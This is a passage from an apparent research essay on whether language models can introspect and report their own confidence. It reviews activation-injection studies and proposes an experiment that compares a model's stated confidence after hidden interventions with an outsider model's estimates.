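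Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the units of the attention mechanism. One group affects whether the model reports an injection, and the other helps select the word. When the researchers reset the first group to its state without an injection, the model mostly stopped reporting a location, even though the second group still carried information about it.

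One argument is that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. This is a reasonable claim about what the word "introspection" means, but it is less helpful for judging whether a model can report its confidence accurately. A model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to tell whether its confidence is nearer to 60% or 90%.

### A test for confidence

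A similar experiment could test reports of credence directly, if it changed a model's confidence and left the text alone.

1. Collect questions that the model has already answered, and keep the text of each question and answer fixed.
2. Find a change to the activations that makes the model act as if it were more or less confident, for example by declining questions at a different threshold. Selecting the change by its effect on stated confidence would assume what the experiment is meant to test.
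3. Apply the change only while the network processes the question and answer, so that it can't push the model directly toward a particular number. Try random changes of the same size for comparison.
4. Ask for the model's confidence in one copy of the conversation and for a choice in another.
5. Give the same text to an outsider, ideally a near-twin that has trained on the model's earlier ratings and choices, and have it estimate the model's confidence.

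Suppose the model's stated confidence in a group of answers is 80%, and its choices imply the same figure. After the change, its choices imply 60%. The outsider sees the same text as before, so its estimate stays at 80%. If the model's stated confidence falls to about 60%, its report draws on something the outsider lacks. If the stated confidence stays at 80%, the report is based either on the text, like the outsider's estimate, or on some other state. A change that lowers the stated confidence without affecting the choices has probably altered only the step that produces the number.

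The outsider is bound to miss a hidden change, so this comparison favors the model. A second comparison, without an intervention, would test whether private access helps in ordinary use. The researchers would check, over many questions, whether the model's statements or the outsider's estimates come closer to the confidence implied by the model's choices.

Researchers have carried out several parts of this test. In separate experiments on Gemma 3 27B, changing the model's activations altered its stated confidence and how often it abstained. It is still unknown whether a single change would move both by matching amounts. Kumaran and colleagues also found that activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, much of which token probabilities could not explain. But an outsider might have guessed many of those ratings from the questions.

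A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which Binder and colleagues cite, tested whether a model predicts what it knows better than other models can predict it. The results were mixed but generally positive. The models tested were about as capable as GPT-3, so the result is little evidence about current ones.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) measures models' confidence after hidden interventions. In one of its eight models, average confidence was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham one. Only two of the eight showed a better-than-chance difference, one of them barely. The confidence was also in the model's report about itself, not in a claim about the world. And a drop in confidence might show only that the intervention had disrupted the model.

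Private access might also come from training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) found that models can learn to report facts about their own processing, such as the probability they had given to the word that came next. The training used the model's current states, because training on an earlier version's states would have rewarded guessing from the text. If a model's credence is its probability of answering "yes", similar training might teach it to report that credence accurately. Its reports would still need to be compared with another model's guesses, because models that learn from similar text often assign similar probabilities, and one may be able to guess another's.
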